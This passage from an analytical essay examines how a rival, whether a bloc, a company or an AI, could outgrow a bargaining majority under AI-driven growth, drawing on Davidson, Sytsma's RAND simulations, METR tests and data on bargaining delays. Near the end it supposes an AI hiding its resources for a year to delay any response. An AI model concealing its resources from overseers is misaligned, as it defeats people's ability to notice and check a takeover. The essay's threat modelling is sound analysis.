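where *Y*₀ is its starting output and *k* sets the speed. Give the rival two points and 98 other groups one point each, and choose *k* so that a group with one point doubles in a year. The rival has 3% of the total after six months and 12% after eleven, and less than a month later it has half. The formula reaches infinity after a year, so no real economy could follow it to the end. But it shows how a rival could look harmless for most of the time in which stopping it would be easy.

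### Outgrowing the rest of the world

Davidson uses this equation to ask whether a country could come to dominate the world economy without attacking anyone. In his example, a fixed lead in time becomes a growing lead in output. If one country's output is 50% larger than another's and both grow by 3% a year, the larger is 14 years ahead. Suppose both then follow the same accelerating path, with the larger still 14 years ahead. Once output doubles every two years, 14 years is seven doublings, and the larger country produces 128 times as much as the smaller.

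Trade weakens this argument. If the rest of the world trades freely, it grows like a single large economy. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so it could not outgrow the other three-quarters by cutting itself off. Davidson concludes that a country or trading bloc would need more than half of world output to outgrow the rest this way. He thinks the United States might reach that share by leading on AI, since Britain's share rose eightfold between 1500 and 1900, and a similar rise would take the American share to about 70%. The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

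Owners of AI who have not yet agreed to form a coalition lose less by bargaining slowly if they buy one another's chips, electricity and models, because this trade already gives them some of the benefits of size without a joint plan. A rival that trades with them gets the same benefits, though, and excluding it would itself require an agreement.

Davidson considers the spread of technology the most serious objection. Followers can copy what a leader has to discover. A leading country could slow the copying only by stopping its own firms from selling abroad, which would make it poorer in the short run. He also expects much of the new machinery to be in other countries, where most of the world's factories and workers already are. For example, American AI might design robots that German workers build in German factories.

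One commenter replied that copying happens at human speed. If the leader's economy ran a hundred times faster than normal, its rivals might still need months to take a new product apart, and by then it would be obsolete. Davidson answered that the rivals would have capable AI too, which would speed up copying as much as invention. They eventually agreed that the answer depended on how far behind the rivals' AI would be. Davidson estimated that during a very rapid burst of AI progress, a six-month lead might be equivalent to having a thousand times as many researchers, each thinking four times as fast.

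A single company is closer to a unified bloc than a country is, because one management can refuse every sale that would help others catch up. Davidson considers a company that acquires $1 trillion of physical capital in a world that has about $400 trillion. If it has nine months before its competitors match its AI, its capital has to double every month to exceed the rest of the world's, since nine doublings make $512 trillion. He expected physical capital to double about once a year just after AGI arrives, so he thought the company would probably fail. He later raised his estimate of its chances, because it could start with more powerful AI than he had first assumed.

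The company would also have to bargain with its suppliers. Davidson's example is ASML, the Dutch firm that makes the most advanced machines for printing chips. ASML could ask for a large share of the profits because it could wait six months and deal with a competitor instead. His critic thought a superintelligent system would find a way around ASML. A unified bloc doesn't need agreement among its own copies, but it faces holdouts among its suppliers until it can make everything itself.

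Davidson also points out that if 51 out of 100 people with equal resources can form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of those 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresee this might refuse to join the first bloc. He thinks a shared ideology, credible promises or a government could hold a bloc together. Owners who want different futures and are in different countries have neither a shared ideology nor a common government, so they would depend on credible promises.

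### Four thousand simulated races

In the RAND Corporation report *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma (2026) studied when a temporary lead in AI becomes permanent. A leader has a decisive economic advantage when feedback keeps widening its lead, so that the follower has no realistic way to restore the balance in time.

In his model two blocs compete, and the leader starts 3 to 24 months ahead. The model tracks the leader's advantage in technology, in how widely it uses AI, and in hardware. Each advantage tends to fade as the follower catches up, but they also reinforce one another. Using more AI produces experience that improves the technology, better technology encourages wider use, and higher income pays for more hardware.

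Suppose a leader's advantages in technology and in use each fade by 20% a year, but each also adds 10% of its own size to the other every year. Together they shrink by about 10% a year, and the follower catches up. If each adds 30% instead, together they grow by about 10% a year, and the lead widens even though each advantage would fade on its own.

Better AI can also speed up the work of improving AI. Suppose the leader's technology is 1.65 times as productive as the follower's, and consider only this effect. With a feedback rate of 0.10 a year, the growth gap keeps widening, so the ratio reaches 3.9 after ten years and 40 after twenty. With a rate of −0.14, the lead shrinks, and the ratio falls to 1.13 after ten years. The rule for a constant growth gap would understate the loss from delay in the first case and overstate it in the second.

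Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations of two blocs over a 20-year period. The blocs converged in about 20% of them. In about half, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's. In most of the rest, the lead grew so slowly that the leader ended up only about 30% richer on average. When AI progress reinforced itself, the hundredfold gap took about ten years on average to appear. A longer head start made a hundredfold gap more likely but hardly changed how often the blocs converged.

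He then let the follower respond once the leader's income was five times its own. The stronger of two policies, which he calls full-stack denial, restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and slows its expansion of hardware. The other, ecosystem containment, limits how widely the leader's AI spreads to other markets. The table gives the share of hundredfold gaps that each policy prevented:

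| Policy, begun at a fivefold gap | AI progress reinforces itself | It does not |
|---|---|---|
| Weak full-stack denial | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| Medium full-stack denial | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Strong full-stack denial | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Medium ecosystem containment | 0.6% | 14.5% |

Early denial helped more than stronger denial later. A follower that began strong denial soon after the leader pulled ahead prevented about a quarter of the hundredfold gaps, even when AI progress reinforced itself.

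None of these percentages is a probability that something will happen, because Sytsma drew each setting at random from a range he chose, and the ranges largely determine the results. For the rate at which a technology lead compounds, he used −0.30 to 0.50. Every positive value makes the blocs diverge in his model, so about five-eighths of the runs were bound to diverge. If he had stopped at 0.10, only a quarter would have been bound to. He reached 0.50 by assuming that automated research makes software progress four times as fast, that half of this progress counts for the wider economy, and that the leader keeps a quarter of the gain. He acknowledges that several other settings have no historical precedent. The right-hand column of the table also rests on only about 80 runs.

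The model is more useful for comparing situations than for predicting one. In it, a delayed response can still work when a lead comes from reinvested income, but seldom works when the lead comes from AI improving itself. Sytsma's follower is a single actor that responds as soon as the gap reaches five, while a follower made up of many owners would also need time to bargain before responding. His leader is also ahead from the start, whereas Christiano's rival begins with 1/99 as much as everyone else combined.

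### How strong the feedback is today

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) tried to measure whether AI already improves itself fast enough for progress to speed up without more people or chips. Better AI makes researchers more productive, but each new improvement tends to be harder to find than the last. Progress speeds up by itself only if the gain in productivity outweighs the added difficulty.

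One calculation measures AI's abilities on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. For the loop in which AI speeds up AI research to sustain itself, each additional point on the index would have to make that research at least 15% more productive. The actual figure since companies began using coding agents is about 9%, a rough estimate based on engineers' reported gains. The loop therefore does not yet sustain itself, but the figure has been rising. Shortages of human judgement, computing power or data could also weaken the loop as it speeds up.

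Even if the figure passed 15%, a leader would not necessarily pull away. The threshold concerns how fast AI improves, while Sytsma's feedback rate concerns how much of the improvement one side keeps. If laboratories publish their methods or competitors copy them quickly, AI progress can speed up everywhere without changing anyone's share.

Other evidence suggests that AI systems still do the easier parts of this research. The Decoder describes a test by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. Contestants in a public competition had made 82 improvements to the training of a small language model, making it 33 times as fast. METR gave six AI models the March 2026 version of the training program and up to $10,000 each to improve it further, and they made only small contributions. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare such agents to robots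 that pick only the low-hanging fruit. Both accounts date from the first half of 2026, and newer systems may do better.

For now, growth in computing power probably matters more than self-improvement. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* reports, citing the research group Epoch AI, that the world's stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022. That rate is between the two growth rates in the fast case, closer to the others' than to the rival's, but it is for the whole market. A rival that buys a constant fraction of the new chips keeps a constant share, and gains on the others only if it buys a growing fraction or uses its chips better.

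The gap between laboratories is also still small, and Amodei estimates it at 6 to 12 months between the United States and China. If a quantity doubles every seven months, a follower that far behind has between a half and a third as much as the leader. If it doubled every month, the same lag would leave the follower with between 1/64 and 1/4,000 as much. So laboratories that look close today could end up with very different resources even if the lag between them didn't grow.

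### Recorded delays and the time available

The formula lets us compare these growth rates with the delays in the historical record. The table shows the share that a rival starting with 1% would hold on the day the others finally agree. In the slower case, the rival's resources double every year and the others' double every three years. In the faster case, the rival's double every four months and the others' double every year.

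| Earlier bargain | Delay | Rival's share, slower case | Rival's share, faster case |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord, after Amodei's essay | 17 days | 1.0% | 1.1% |
| Oil companies on unexplored federal land | 6 months | 1.3% | 2.0% |
| Average regional trade agreement | 28 months | 2.9% | 20% |
| EU AI Act, from proposal to entry into force | 39 months | 4.3% | 48% |
| Oil companies on developed fields | 4 to 9 years | 6% to 39% | 72% to over 99% |
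| Average sovereign default | 8.5 years | 34% | over 99% |

A coalition that took as long to bargain as states negotiating a trade agreement would lose little in the slower case but a fifth of all resources in the faster one. Even if it bargained as fast as the quickest owners of developed oil fields, it would lose its majority in the faster case. Nearly all these delays leave out talks that never succeeded, so the table understates the coalition's losses.

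The calculation is also too pessimistic because people negotiated all these agreements at the ordinary speed of lawyers and ministries. The growth gap in the faster case is exactly three times the gap in the slower one. If the AI behind that growth also let the members negotiate three times as fast, they would lose the same share in both cases, which is 2.9% for the trade agreement. AI might speed up drafting and checking that much, but it would not necessarily shorten the wait for the other side to give in.

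### Whether a growing loss hurries anyone

Bargainers who see a rival catching up have more reason to settle with each month that passes. In the faster case, the rival gains about 1 percentage point of the total in the first six months of talks and more than 6 in the last six months of the second year. If bargainers respond to what they lose by waiting, they should become more willing to concede as that loss grows.

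In a war of attrition they do, but this does not save them much. Suppose two equal sides could form a coalition that would grow as fast as the rival, so that signing freezes the rival's share. Whichever side gives in gets 10 points less than the other. Each side bears half of the yearly loss to the rival, and the earlier formula sets its rate of conceding. The chance that they are still arguing when the rival has gained *x* points is then

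e^(−*x* ÷ 10)

The growth rate does not appear in this formula. Half of all such standoffs are still unresolved when the rival has gained about 7 points. The rival takes 4.6 years to gain that much in the slower case and 1.5 years in the faster one, so the bargainers settle sooner when the rival grows faster. But they still lose the whole stake on average, here 10 points, as in the earlier examples.

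Larger groups do worse. Suppose each of 99 owners has one point, and the talks can end if any one of them gives up a tenth of hers. Each bears only a ninety-ninth of the loss from waiting and would rather someone else conceded. Together they lose an average of about 9.8 points to the rival before one concedes, nearly a hundred times the tenth of a point she gives up.

More equal terms reduce the loss from delay more than greater fear of the rival does. If the two sides were arguing over 2 points instead of 10, they would lose about 2 points to the rival.

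Real bargainers may not follow the formula. Belgium's parties reached a budget agreement the day after a ratings agency cut the country's credit rating, which suggests that a sudden, visible loss can push people to agree when a gradual one did not. A rival's growth seldom causes such a loss. Early on, when agreement would save the most, the loss is too small to feel urgent, and owners may reasonably doubt forecasts that the rival will outgrow them by enough to make it large.

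### Stopping the rival instead of keeping up

The calculations so far assume that the members must match their rival's growth. Christiano thought a majority would not need to, because it could stop a minority from doing harm. A coalition formed to prevent harm has to agree on much less than one formed to share a common pool, and it can work even if some owners don't join.

Suppose that stopping the rival takes twice its resources. If all the other owners join the coalition, they can stop the rival until it holds a third of the total, which takes 8.4 years in the slower case and 2.8 in the faster one. If only 40% of them by resources join, they have 6.5 years or 2.2 years. Waiting for the other 60% therefore leaves less time to act if it takes more than about two years in the slower case or eight months in the faster one. If owners with 40% can agree quickly, they should probably sign and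 invite the others later. If growth depends on size, the others also have reason to worry about this smaller bloc, since it could later outgrow them.

The others can start negotiating only once they learn about the rival. If an AI hid its resources for the first year of the faster case, more than a third of the 2.8 years would pass before anyone could begin. Agreeing on a reason to act could also take time. Davidson's country outgrows the world by trading and investing, without breaking any international norm, so its neighbours would first have to agree that growing too fast is a reason to act.

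Nuclear weapons may also prevent either side from using force. A fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told Davidson that the American economy is 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times that of North Korea, yet the United States cannot dominate either because both have nuclear weapons. Such weapons might also protect the independence of countries that fell far behind an AI-driven economy, at least until the leader found a technical way to disarm them. But if the rival had nuclear weapons, the majority could not safely stop it by force and would have to rely on keeping up.
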